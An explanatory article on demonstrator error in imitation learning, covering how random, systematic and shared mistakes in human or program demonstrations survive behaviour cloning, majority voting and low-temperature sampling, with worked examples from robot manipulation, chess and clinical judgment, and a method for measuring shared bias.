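# Random and systematic demonstrator error in imitation learning

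## Imitation learning and the two kinds of demonstrator error

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from recordings of people, or other programs, doing it. It suits tasks that are easier to show than to specify. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues point out in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) that many people who could never program a robot can still demonstrate what it should do. One of the earliest successes was ALVINN, a Carnegie Mellon University project of the 1980s, in which a neural network with a single hidden layer of five units learned to steer a vehicle from images of the road. Much larger networks now learn to control robot arms and humanoids in the same way. Language models also start with imitation learning, since they are first trained to predict text that people wrote.

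The people who supply the recordings make mistakes. They overshoot, hesitate, and repeat what a bad teacher taught them. Some of these mistakes largely disappear in training, so the trained system can do better than any of the people it learned from. The system learns others unchanged, and nothing in training marks them as mistakes.

### Six people and a square nut

The running example is Square, a simulated task in which a robot arm has to place a square nut over a rod. Square is part of robomimic, a public collection of demonstrations and code released with *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021). Six people steered the arm remotely and recorded 50 demonstrations each. The robomimic team rated two of them as experienced, two as adequate and two as inexperienced.

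The arm's *situation* at any moment (technical papers usually say "state") is the position of the gripper, how far it is open, and where the nut and rod are. The operator responds with an *action*, a small command to the arm. A demonstration is a sequence of these pairs of situation and action. At 20 steps a second, 25 seconds of steering produce 500 pairs.

A *demonstrator* is a person or program whose recorded actions serve as training examples. All six operators are demonstrators, and a scripted controller could be one too. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The *imitator* is the policy trained to match the demonstrators. A *mentor* is a demonstrator whom a running agent can ask to choose an action. If one of the six operators stayed on call after training so that the arm could hand over control at a difficult moment, that operator would be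 its mentor.

### What behaviour cloning copies

The simplest form of imitation learning is *behaviour cloning*, which trains a policy to predict what the demonstrator did in a given situation. Training goes through the recorded pairs of situation and action in small batches. The penalty for each pair is −ln π(a | s), where π(a | s) is the probability that the current policy gives to the recorded action a in situation s. The penalty is about 0.7 if that probability is one half, and about 4.6 if it is one in a hundred. Training then adjusts the policy's parameters to reduce the average penalty, which raises the probability of the recorded actions.

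The formula has no term for whether an action was good. Suppose the nut hangs just above the rod at 60 moments in the recordings, and the operator lowers it straight in 45 of them and tilts it first in the other 15. The policy with the lowest average penalty gives the straight descent a probability of 0.75 and the tilt 0.25, whether tilting is an improvement or a mistake. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, explicitly states the method's assumption that the expert acts optimally. When that assumption is false, even a policy that imitates the expert perfectly performs badly.

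The robomimic data show how literal the copying can be. Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, trained some policies only on the two experienced operators and others only on the two inexperienced ones. Among successes that needed a single grasp, the inexperienced operators took 1.74 times as long as the experienced ones to get from grasping the nut to placing it. Policies trained on 100 of their demonstrations took 1.95 times as long as policies trained on 100 from the experienced pair. With a limit of 25 seconds the two sets of policies succeeded in 35% and 55% of attempts. With 100 seconds the figures were 52% and 57%, so most of the apparent gap in skill was slowness that the policies had picked up from their demonstrators. (On a second task, moving a can between bins, extra time closed much less of the gap.)

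Behaviour cloning also gives more weight to slow operators, because their demonstrations contain more recorded timesteps. When Guo and colleagues mixed equal numbers of demonstrations from both pairs, robomimic's default training procedure drew 66% of its examples from the inexperienced pair.

The subject here is only the error already present in the demonstrations. An imitator also makes its own errors, which can lead it into situations that no demonstrator recorded and accumulate there, as Gao, Gautam and colleagues explain in *Physical AI* (2026).

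### Two questions about a mistake

People who discuss demonstrator error often conflate whether a mistake is predictable from the situation with whether the demonstrators share it.

*Random error* varies from one demonstration to the next and cannot be predicted from the situation. For example, a trembling hand pushes the gripper slightly left in one demonstration and slightly right in the next, and information about the nut and the rod would not help predict which. All six operators may tremble, but their jolts are independent of one another.

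Now suppose that one operator always approaches the rod from the left with the nut tilted, and usually has to correct at the last moment. This is a *systematic error*, meaning one that recurs predictably in a given kind of situation, but the other five operators do not make it.

Finally, suppose all six learned from the same instructor, who told them to open the gripper before the nut is fully down. The mistake is again predictable, but now all six make it in the same direction, so it is a *shared error*.

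| Mistake | Predictable from the situation? | Common to the demonstrators? | Likely result in pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand tremor | No | No | Mostly cancels |
| One operator's tilted approach | Yes, for that operator | No | Can cancel |
| Early release that everyone learned | Yes | Yes | The imitator learns it as part of the task |
| Overshoot on days when the video link lags | No, if the recording omits the lag | Yes, among that day's operators | Depends on how many days had the fault |

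The last row covers the remaining combination, which is rarer. It needs a cause that affects several demonstrators at once and leaves no trace in the recorded situation. That cause need not be shared training. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, 2026) describes operators who see an overshoot only after it has happened, because the picture reaches them late, and who then stop and steer back. In the team's simulated tests with a target 2 cm across, an extra delay of 200 milliseconds doubled the average time to reach it, from about 13 to about 26 seconds. If the delay is always there, every operator on that equipment will record the same overshoots and corrections, however well trained they are, so the error is shared.

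One person's habit causes most of the confusion. All 50 of that operator's demonstrations use the tilted approach, so an imitator trained only on them will learn to tilt when placing a nut. In the full set of 300, the tilted approach accounts for only a sixth of the demonstrations. If the other five operators come in straight, or have habits that point in other directions, the straight approach is what most of the data have in common. Someone deciding whether to trust an imitator therefore needs to know whose demonstrations it was trained on, as well as whether an error is systematic.

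Pooling demonstrators does not always help, hence the "can" in the table. Guo and colleagues worked out how much a demonstration from each pair of operators helped when the training set came from that pair alone, and used this to predict how many demonstrations a half-and-half mixture would need to reach a given success rate. The mixture needed 13% more than predicted, and the excess remained when they retrained with every demonstration drawn equally often. Even with the two experienced operators, policies trained on 40 demonstrations from one succeeded more often than policies trained on 40 from both. Two or four people may be too few for their habits to cancel, or some of the habits may not have been mistakes. Gao and colleagues give the example of a cup that one person grasps by the handle and another by the rim, where the average of the two grasps may not hold the cup.

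### Predictable from what?

Whether an error counts as random depends on what the recording contains. The Maniformer team placed a block outside the view of the robot's cameras and had an operator pick it up with the nearer of the robot's two hands. The operator could see the block, but the policy trained on those demonstrations could not, and it chose the correct hand 50% of the time. When operators instead made the robot lean over and look before choosing, the trained policy chose correctly every time. The operators in the first set-up made no mistakes, but their choices looked random in the recorded data. A systematic error can look random for the same reason, if it depends on something that the operator saw and the cameras did not record.

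A demonstrator can make systematic errors and still be right most of the time. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) illustrates this with an emergency doctor. A doctor is unlikely to leave obvious heart attacks untreated, either at random or every time, and is more likely to ignore or misweigh some piece of evidence. Such a doctor does well with most patients but makes mistakes with those for whom that evidence matters. These mistakes are entirely predictable, but only to someone who knows which patients those are.

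*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) argues against assuming that human error is mostly random, even though that assumption makes the mathematics easier. It addresses the related problem of working out what people want from what they choose. If a bias repeatedly keeps someone from an option they would prefer, a method that allows only for random errors will conclude that they do not prefer it. Real groups of demonstrators probably make both random and systematic errors. Beginners at remote control are slower than experts, make more errors and move less steadily, according to research reviewed in *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (2026). That description covers both random errors, such as tremors, and systematic ones, such as bad habits.

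### Which mistakes survive

When demonstrators err independently, their mistakes tend to differ while their correct actions agree, so an imitator that copies the most common action can outperform every one of them. But the imitator will also copy any mistake that most of them share.

*Transcendence* (2024) describes generative models, which learn to produce text or moves like those in their training data, as taking an implicit majority vote among the people who produced that data. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Abreu, Zhang and colleagues tested this idea by simulating 100 experts on a set of invented facts. Each expert had only a fifth of the facts right and got the rest wrong independently of the others. A language model trained on their combined writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most probable answer. But the researchers built that independence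 into the simulation, and they warn that real non-experts often share misconceptions, in which case a majority vote may not help.

Programs increasingly serve as demonstrators, and they can also make the same errors as one another. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested a set of language models on multiple-choice questions and found that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model answered correctly on more than 98% of the questions. The study did not train an imitator, but one trained on the 15 models' answers would have the same majority errors in its training data.

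The results are less clear on a physical robot. Maniformer trained four policies to move a block, replacing none, 20%, 50% or 80% of the clean demonstrations with ones that contained pauses and detours. With 80% replaced, the policy reproduced about 90% of the extra distance in its demonstrations but only about 45% of the extra jerk, a measure of how abruptly acceleration changes. This loosely fits the distinction between the two kinds of error, because a jolt at a particular instant is hard to predict, while a roundabout route is a pattern the policy can learn. However, Maniformer did not sort the motions by predictability and tested only one task.

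Another of its experiments shows that errors can harm a policy even when they add up to zero across a data set. The team shifted the recorded joint angles by fixed amounts, up in some batches of demonstrations and down in others, so that the shifts cancelled out overall. The resulting policy succeeded in 20% of trials, compared with 63% with clean data. The shifts affected the recorded situations but not the operators' movements, and each lasted for a whole demonstration.

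### Human conduct as the standard of safety

Some proposals for cautious agents use a human's behaviour as the standard for acceptable conduct, so the human's errors become part of the standard. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, design an agent that plans for the worst case it considers plausible and can defer to a mentor, who may be a person or a policy already known to be safe. They show that the agent will eventually do at least about as well as the mentor. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, use no rewards. Their imitator asks the demonstrator for help when it is unsure, and their main result limits how likely it is to bring about any event that would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge.

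Such a standard is appealing because nobody can list in advance every way a capable machine might do harm, and a careful person avoids most of them without a list. But the standard is relative to the demonstrators. If the early release that all six operators learned makes them drop the nut in one attempt out of ten, an imitator that drops it equally often meets the standard. A dropped nut does little harm, but an agent that defers to the emergency doctor will receive the same misjudgement each time the neglected evidence matters, and a second doctor from the same medical school may well confirm it.

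## Working out whether an error will average away

Whether an error cancels depends on how the demonstrators' mistakes are distributed over the possible actions and on how the imitator combines many recorded actions into one of its own. If the action is a quantity, such as how far to move the gripper, the imitator can settle on a value between two recorded ones. It can't do this when the action is a choice between separate options, such as which chess piece to move, so the arithmetic is different.

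### When the action is a quantity

Suppose that one situation has a single right command, a*, for example to move the gripper 50 millimetres to the right. Demonstrator i gives the command

a_i = a* + b + e_i

where b is a bias that all demonstrators share and e_i is an individual error. The individual errors average zero and have standard deviation s. A least-squares imitator predicts the value m that makes the average of (a_i − m)² as small as possible. (Behaviour cloning amounts to the same thing when the policy is a bell curve of fixed width, because the penalty −ln π is then the squared distance from the centre, up to constants.) The best m is the mean of the recorded commands, which equals a* + b plus the mean of the individual errors. If those errors are independent, their mean shrinks towards zero as demonstrations accumulate, and the imitator's squared error tends to b².

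A demonstrator's expected squared error is b² + s², where b is the shared bias and s is the standard deviation of the individual errors. With enough data, the individual errors average out and the imitator's squared error falls to b². Suppose one team has a shared bias of 3 mm and individual errors of 10 mm, and another has a shared bias of 10 mm and individual errors of 3 mm. Demonstrators on both teams have a root-mean-square error of about 10.4 mm, but the first team's imitator would then be off by 3 mm and the second team's by 10 mm.

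Checking the imitators against fresh demonstrations gives the opposite ranking. The typical gap between prediction and new recording approaches s, which is 10 mm for the first team and 3 mm for the second. The second team's imitator is worse but looks better because its demonstrators agree more closely with one another, so b needs a separate measurement.

Errors can also be partly shared. Let every pair of individual errors have correlation r. The variance of their sum is then n·s² from the n errors themselves plus n(n − 1)·r·s² from the pairs, and dividing by n² gives the variance of their mean:

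s² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

The second term vanishes as n grows and the first does not. With s = 10 mm, the remaining standard deviation is as follows.

| Number of demonstrations | r = 0 | r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 mm | 10 mm |
| 6 | 4.1 mm | 5.8 mm |
| 100 | 1.0 mm | 4.6 mm |
| 1,000 | 0.3 mm | 4.5 mm |

With a correlation of 0.2, demonstrations after the first few dozen do little to reduce the average error. Each error can be split into a common part with variance r·s² and a private part with variance (1 − r)·s². The private parts cancel, but the common part takes a single value for the whole data set, so it acts just like an addition to b. A lagging video link would have this effect if all the demonstrations were recorded on one day. If they were recorded over many days, with a different lag each day, the resulting error would average out.

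The formula also gives an effective number of independent demonstrations, n / (1 + (n − 1)r), which cannot exceed 1/r. *Odds Law* (2026), a theoretical paper on how groups of problem-solvers become reliable, calculates that a thousand voters with a correlation of 0.1 are worth about ten independent ones. In *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), which concerns language models that vote on competition mathematics, eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3 count as 2.6. The same paper rejects the remedy of giving each attempt a different strategy, such as trying small cases first or working backwards. Instructing demonstrators to vary their approach may therefore not make their errors independent.

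For a data set like Square, how far error averages away usually depends mostly on the number of operators. Suppose operators' habits differ with a standard deviation of 8 mm, and each operator's tremor varies between demonstrations with a standard deviation of 6 mm, for a combined standard deviation of 10 mm. With six operators giving 50 demonstrations each, the average error has a variance of 64/6 + 36/300 mm², or a standard deviation of 3.3 mm. Collecting ten times as many demonstrations from the same six people still leaves 3.3 mm. Twelve operators giving 25 demonstrations each, which is the same amount of data as the original set, reduce it to 2.3 mm.

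All of this assumes that there is only one right command. When two different commands are both right, as with the cup that people grasp by the handle or by the rim, their mean can be wrong even if no demonstrator made a mistake.

### Psychologists and pilots

Psychologists studied this kind of averaging long before anyone trained robots by demonstration. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, used 29 clinical psychologists' ratings of 861 psychiatric patients on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. The psychologists saw only each patient's scores on a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear equation that predicted the ratings from 11 questionnaire scores. The fitting did not use the patients' actual diagnoses, so this was behaviour cloning with a very simple policy. Goldberg then compared the psychologists' ratings and the equations' predictions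 with those diagnoses.

| Source of the ratings | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Equation imitating a typical psychologist | 0.31 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Equation imitating that average | 0.33 |
| Best linear equation for the diagnoses themselves | 0.46 |

The equation did better than the psychologist it imitated in 86% of cases, and in 79% when Goldberg fitted the equations on a seventh of the patients and tested them on the rest. The proposed explanation was that psychologists have good and bad days and do not always rate the same profile the same way, whereas an equation is consistent. But the equation also loses any valid part of a judgment that a weighted sum of scores cannot express. For a single psychologist, the gain from consistency was larger than this loss. Averaging the judgments of 29 psychologists had already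 removed most of the inconsistency, so imitating the average brought only the loss.

However, the gain from 0.28 to 0.31 may not all come from removing noise. In *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, Dawes reviewed situations in which linear equations whose weights were random except for their sign outperformed both human judges and the equations fitted to those judges. In an example from *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, weighting test scores, grades and college selectivity equally gave a correlation of 0.48 with later faculty ratings of students, compared with 0.19 for the admissions committee. On some tasks, a weighted sum evidently predicts well even when its weights don't come from the judges. The rise from 0.28 to 0.35 is better evidence for averaging, because pooling the psychologists' ratings imposes no particular form on them.

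The pooled ratings also show where averaging stops helping. Goldberg measured how closely the weights implicit in the ratings agreed with the best weights for the diagnoses, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The typical psychologist scored 0.68 and the averaged ratings of all 29 scored 0.72, so the psychologists shared most of their misweighting. The formula for correlated errors supports this conclusion. If averaging 29 equally good sets of ratings improves them only from 0.28 to 0.35, they must correlate with one another at roughly 0.6, and averaging an unlimited number of similar psychologists would still reach only about 0.35. Goldberg quotes Cronbach and Gleser's 1965 warning that if judges share a misconception about the value of some piece of information, an equation that simulates them will reproduce it.

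Researchers who cloned pilots reported a similar effect, which they called the "clean-up effect". *Learning to Fly* (Sammut, Hurst and colleagues, 1992) describes an autopilot built from logs of people flying a simulated aircraft. According to *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001), three people flew the same plan 30 times each, producing about 90,000 recorded events. A program turned each person's log into decision trees, which are nested rules such as "if the nose is low and the aircraft is moving, pull up". The researchers then pruned branches from the trees until the autopilot could no longer fly the plan. Pruning removed branches that only explained a moment of inattention or an overcorrection, and the autopilot flew very smoothly with the remaining rules. Michie, Bain and Hayes-Michie had reported the same effect in 1990.

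Two details limit what the flight experiments can show. The autopilot also averaged its recent control settings before applying them, which alone would make a flight smoother. Each autopilot also learned from only one pilot, because the pilots flew differently (a pilot can hold altitude with either the throttle or the elevators). Pruning could remove that pilot's lapses, but there was no data from other pilots to compare the pilot's habits with.

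Freitas, Camacho and Silva (2023), in *Performing Aerobatic Maneuver with Imitation Learning*, pooled demonstrations from 25 amateurs, with about 150 attempts at each of three aerobatic manoeuvres. They found that the trained controllers sometimes flew better than the people. In the Split-S, where the pilot rolls the aircraft upside down and then pulls through a downward half-loop, four of the best controller's five test flights ranked with the best quarter of the human attempts. That controller had trained on the data without the worst tenth, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of averaging from that of selection, and five flights is a small sample.

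### When the action is a choice

An imitator that chooses among discrete actions learns a probability for each one rather than averaging them. Suppose that in some situation the demonstrators take the right action 40% of the time and each of six wrong actions 10% of the time. An imitator that reproduces these probabilities will also be right 40% of the time, but one that always takes the most likely action will be right every time, even though most of the demonstrations were wrong.

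If all the wrong demonstrations instead show the same action, that action has a probability of 60%. The demonstrators are right as often as before, and so is an imitator that samples from the learned probabilities. But an imitator that takes the most likely action is now always wrong.

*Temperature* gives a range of options between these extremes. It is a setting, written τ, that sharpens or flattens the learned probabilities before the imitator draws an action:

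π_τ(a | s) = π(a | s)^(1/τ) / Σ π(a′ | s)^(1/τ)

The sum runs over all possible actions a′. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, each probability is squared before rescaling. In the first example, the right action then has a weight of 0.16 and each of the other six actions has a weight of 0.01, so the right action's new probability is 0.16/0.22, or 73%. In the second example, its new probability is 0.16/(0.16 + 0.36), or 31%.

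| Temperature | Right, if the errors scatter over six actions | Right, if the errors all fall on one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 16% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

Lowering the temperature makes the most common action even more common, whether it is right or wrong. If the gripper opens too early in 60% of the demonstrations of some situation in Square, an imitator at a low temperature will open it too early every time.

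The right action only has to be more common than any other single action, even if it falls short of a majority. If there are m possible actions and the mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong ones, the right action is the most common whenever its probability exceeds 1/m. With two actions, the demonstrators must be right more than half the time, and with a hundred, slightly more than 1% of the time is enough.

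This explains how the language model of Abreu and colleagues could outperform the simulated experts it learned from, each of whom had only a fifth of the facts right. To make an expert wrong about a fact, the researchers replaced one item in it with another of the same type, such as one fictional country with another. With 100 experts, about 20 give the right answer to any question. If there are 50 countries to choose from, the 80 wrong answers average fewer than two per wrong country. With only four countries, each wrong one would get about 27, and the right answer would usually lose. The gain also depended on temperature, and at a temperature of 1 the model's accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20%.

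The effect of a minority habit depends on whether the imitator averages a quantity or chooses between actions. If one operator in six tilts the nut by 12 degrees and the others do not tilt it, a least-squares imitator tilts it by 2 degrees. An imitator that chooses between tilting and not tilting, at a low temperature, does not tilt it at all. Choosing the likeliest action can therefore remove a rare error completely, but it can also make the imitator repeat a common error every time, when averaging would have reduced it.

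### Votes that are not independent

Taking the most likely action amounts to holding a vote among the demonstrations. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) gives a standard bound for votes between two options. If each of K independent voters errs with probability at most δ, where δ is below one half, the majority is wrong with probability at most exp(−2K(½ − δ)²). For voters who err 40% of the time, the bound is about 14% with 100 voters and less than 1 in 20,000 with 500.

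The same paper describes an experiment in which the assumption of independence failed badly. Language models predicted how individual citizens would vote, with five runs for each prediction. Anthropic's Claude gave the same answer in all five runs for more than 99% of the citizens, and Meta's Llama did so for 84–90%. Five runs did not represent the worst-served group of voters any better than one run did. If a program demonstrates what to do in the same situation five times, the five demonstrations may likewise be no more informative than one.

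*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) shows that when each vote is either right or wrong, the variance of the vote share follows the same formula as before, so it too stops shrinking when errors correlate. But the majority's choice can be nearly certain even when the vote share still varies. *Odds Law* proves that, as voters are added, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the share of situations in which a typical voter is more likely to be wrong than right. Suppose demonstrators choose between two actions and are right 60% of the time on average. If that rate holds in every situation, a large enough vote is almost always right. But if they are right 90% of the time in two thirds of situations and always wrong in the remaining third, the vote fails in that third however many demonstrators take part.

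Whether voting will help therefore depends on whether there are situations in which most demonstrators choose the same wrong action. Average accuracy does not measure this.

### Why an exact copy cannot beat the best demonstrator

*Transcendence* turns these ideas into theorems about imitators. The first sets a limit. Suppose k demonstrators contribute equally to the data in every situation, and an imitator with unlimited data reproduces the resulting probabilities exactly. Its policy is then the average of the demonstrators' policies. The expected reward in a situation is a weighted sum, with the action probabilities as weights, so averaging the policies also averages the rewards:

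R(imitator) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_k) / k ≤ the largest R_i

An imitator that copies its demonstrators exactly behaves as if it picked one of them with equal probability in each situation. If three demonstrators make the right choice 50%, 60% and 70% of the time, the imitator makes it 60% of the time. The proof depends on these equal weights. If people instead demonstrate mostly what they know, an exact copy can beat the best demonstrator.

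By the second theorem, if always taking the most likely action would earn more than the best demonstrator does, then the imitator also earns more at any temperature below some threshold. The paper gives two cases in which this happens. In one, a single demonstrator knows the right action but often picks at random. In the other, each of several demonstrators is competent in a different set of situations and picks at random elsewhere. With ten possible actions, a lone demonstrator who picks at random nine times out of ten will choose the right action 19% of the time and each wrong one 9% of the time. Ten specialists, of whom one knows the right action and nine guess, produce the same shares. In both cases, an imitator sampling at a low enough temperature will almost always choose the right action.

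In practice, a lead of 19% over 9% is easy to miss. Twenty recordings of the situation would contain about four of the right action and about two of each of the nine wrong ones, so a wrong action could easily appear most often by chance. The theorem rules this out by assuming unlimited data, which is least realistic in rare situations.

The paper's theorems use an unusual definition of temperature, exp(π(a | s)/τ) rescaled to sum to 1. This applies the exponential to the probabilities themselves, while the usual formula applies it to their logarithms. A temperature of 1 therefore changes the policy. In the example with one right action at 40% and six wrong ones at 10% each, it lowers the right action to 18%. The two formulas agree as the temperature approaches zero, which is all the proofs require. In its experiments, the paper describes a temperature of 1 as the original distribution, which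 fits the usual formula.

### The chess experiments

To test the theory, the researchers trained networks similar to language models on human chess games from the website Lichess. Each network learned to predict the text of a game without being given the rules or a picture of the board. One was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The researchers then rated the networks by having each play 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three of its weaker levels.

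At a temperature of 0.001, the networks capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, well above that of any player in their training data. At a temperature of 1, they did not exceed their caps. The network capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap at any temperature.

To find out where the gain came from, the researchers took 100 games that the first network had played at the low temperature and, for each of its moves, sampled 100 alternatives at a temperature of 1. Stockfish estimated the chance of winning after each. The low temperature raised that chance by only 2.15 percentage points on average, from 37.8% to just under 40%, but the gain was above 5 points in some positions. The network picked Stockfish's preferred move 29.6% of the time at the low temperature and 22.6% at a temperature of 1. This fits players who mostly play sensibly and occasionally blunder, each in their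 own way. The vote changes little in most positions, but in a few it avoids a blunder that would have decided the game.

The vote was only approximate, because the networks wrote each move one character at a time and the temperature applied to each character, not to the whole move. Suppose five knight moves have a probability of 10% each, one queen move has 30%, and moves by other pieces share the remaining 20%. The letter for the knight is the most likely first character, at 50%, so the network plays a knight move even though the queen move is the most popular single move.

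The researchers think the third network did not improve because its training data lacked diversity. They suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like a noisy version of a player rated 1500, but that a player rated 1500 does not play like a noisy version of one rated 2000. In support, they measured how varied the players' moves were in common positions and found less variety as the rating cap rose. On this account, stronger players agree more often, including on some moves that are wrong. However, the measurement covers only positions with more than 100 recorded moves, which leaves out most of the middle of the game.

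The networks may also have been too small to play better. All had about 50 million parameters, and none ended far above 1500. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a network of the same size and type on games with an average rating of 1690, and judged that average to be above the network's ability. If a larger network trained on the same capped games also stopped at 1500, shared errors would be the more likely explanation.

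### When the context reveals who is acting

So far the vote has included everyone in the data. That requires an imitator that cannot tell the demonstrators apart. If it also has some context c, such as the last few seconds of movement or the earlier moves of a game, the policy that best predicts the data is

π(a | s, c) = Σ P(k | s, c) × π_k(a | s)

where P(k | s, c) is the probability that demonstrator k is the one acting, given the situation and the context. With no clues, each of the six operators in Square has a weight of about one sixth. If the context shows a tilted approach from the left, nearly all the weight moves to the one operator who does that, and the vote has a single voter. A low temperature will still remove that operator's tremor, but it will preserve the habit. Once the arm is running alone, the context consists of its own movements, so one early movement that happens to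 resemble this operator's could commit it to the operator's style for the rest of the attempt.

*Offline Learning of Controllable Diverse Behaviors* (2025) adds a style variable to the policy so that it can reproduce each demonstrator's behaviour, because a single policy that sees only the current situation averages those behaviours out. The variable is useful to a developer who wants variety, but it may also preserve errors that averaging would have cancelled.

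An imitator can work out a demonstrator's level without a label. Karvonen's network saw only the text of chess games, but a simple classifier reading its internal activity could tell players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with about 69% when applied to an untrained network. Against the weakest level of Stockfish, the network won 69.6% of 5,000 games from the normal starting position and 16.7% of 5,000 games from positions reached by 20 random moves. Adding a "skill vector" to its internal activity, computed from the difference between strong and weak players' games, raised its win rate from the random positions to 43.2%.

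Karvonen suggests that random moves look like weak play, so the network continues as a weak player would. Random positions are also unfamiliar and may be harder to play, and the vector did not restore the original win rate. But the vector more than doubled the number of wins without further training, which is difficult to explain if the network could not already play better. From the normal starting position, the vector improved the win rate only slightly, to 72.3%.

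In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, a chess network that receives a player's rating directly and is trained to predict what a human of that rating would play, mistakes included. They selected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders when given a low rating and finds the best move when given a high one. For ratings below 1200, it chose the best move in 14.4% of these positions. Yet its internal activity represented features of the board, such as threats to particular pieces, about equally well at every rating. When they retrained only the last layer to pick the best move, accuracy for the low ratings rose to 82.8% on new positions.

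The positions were chosen for this contrast, and the retraining used known best moves, so 82.8% does not measure Maia-2's general playing strength. But the experiment shows that an imitator can reproduce a weak player's blunders even when it has most of the information needed to avoid them. In that case more demonstrators will not help, because the imitator averages only over players of the stated level. The networks in *Transcendence* also had the earlier moves of each game as input, yet they outplayed everyone they had learned from. Recognising a level is less harmful than recognising a person, since thousands of players rated 1000 make different mistakes.

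## Finding out which kind of error the demonstrations contain

Whether averaging will help depends on how much each demonstrator varies, how much the demonstrators differ from one another, and how far the group as a whole is from the right action. All three are hard to estimate from an ordinary data set, because no two recorded situations are quite alike and nobody has noted the right action. A developer can measure them in a small extra recording session.

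### Recording the same situations twice

The developer chooses situations that matter for the task and has several demonstrators act in each one twice, with an identical setup every time. The two attempts should be on different days if possible, so that demonstrators do not just repeat what they remember, and so that a fault such as a lagging video link does not affect both. The developer also establishes the right action in each situation from a source other than the demonstrators.

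Suppose each person presses a plug into a socket twice, and the correct force is 50 newtons. Half the squared gap between a person's two attempts estimates the variance within that person, so someone who presses with 60 newtons and then 67 contributes an estimate of 49/2, or about 25. If the variance of people's averages is 76.5, then 12.5 of it comes from variation within people (25, halved because each average covers two attempts), and the remaining 64 reflects differences in habit between people. The group's overall average is 56 newtons, 6 above the correct force.

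| Part of the error | Size | Squared | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation within a person | 5 newtons | 25 | More demonstrations |
| Differences between people | 8 newtons | 64 | More people |
| Gap between the group's average and the correct force | 6 newtons | 36 | Nothing in the demonstrations |

A single demonstration has a mean squared error of 36 + 64 + 25 = 125. Averaging across people can remove 89 of this if their habits are independent, but not the remaining 36. With enough people, an imitator that averages would be off by 6 newtons, compared with about 11 for a typical demonstration.

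The gap of 6 newtons is the most important figure and the hardest to measure precisely. With six people acting twice each, the group's average has a standard error of about 3.6 newtons, so a gap of 6 could easily be chance. Ten attempts each would reduce the standard error only to 3.3, but 24 people acting twice each would reduce it to 1.8, and a gap of 6 would then be hard to attribute to chance.

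The developer should calculate the gap separately for each kind of situation and keep its sign. If people press stiff plugs 6 newtons too hard and loose ones 6 newtons too softly, the average gap is zero, but an imitator that can tell the plugs apart will learn both mistakes.

When the action is a choice, the session yields frequencies instead of variances. Suppose each demonstrator is wrong in 30% of situations. If the mistakes were purely random, someone who got a situation wrong once would get it wrong again 30% of the time, and two people would both be wrong in 9% of situations. A higher repeat rate suggests personal habits, and a higher joint rate suggests situations that mislead people in general. But random mistakes are also more frequent in harder situations, which raises both rates. Checking whether the wrong actions match is therefore more informative, because matching mistakes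 can outnumber the right action. The recordings also show each person's accuracy, which some training methods use to weight demonstrators.

### What agreement cannot show

A second group of people might have the same spread as the first but no shared bias, and a task that needs a force of 56 newtons. Their recordings would look the same as the first group's, although on average the second group is right and the first presses 6 newtons too hard. No calculation that uses only the recordings can tell the two groups apart, whether it measures variance, correlation or how well a policy predicts new demonstrations. Recruiting more people would only make the estimate of the average, 56 newtons, more precise.

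Disagreement is more informative than agreement, because when two people choose incompatible actions, at least one of them must be wrong. Agreement can mean either that both are right or that something has misled them both.

The standard has to come from a source other than the demonstrations. For the plug, it could come from a gauge that records the force at which plugs seat without cracking. For a diagnosis, it could come from a later test result, and for many tasks from an expert with more time and information than the demonstrators had. Random errors in the standard average out over many situations, but a bias it shares with the demonstrators is more harmful. If the instructor who taught the group also sets the standard, and presses 4 newtons too hard, the measured gap shrinks from 6 newtons to 2.

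### Where shared errors come from

Four causes of shared error are common, and for each one a developer can change the suspected cause and leave everything else alone.

| Cause | Example | Comparison that could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Common training | One instructor taught everyone to release the nut early | Demonstrators who learned elsewhere |
| Missing information | The video shows no depth, so everyone stops short of the rod | The same people with a second camera view |
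| Recording interface | The joystick is too sensitive, so everyone overshoots | The same people with a different controller |
| Instructions | A request to work quickly leads everyone to skip checking the grip | The same task with reworded instructions |

If the group's average action changes, the suspected cause affects it. The comparison does not show which version is right, so it can only supplement the independent standard.

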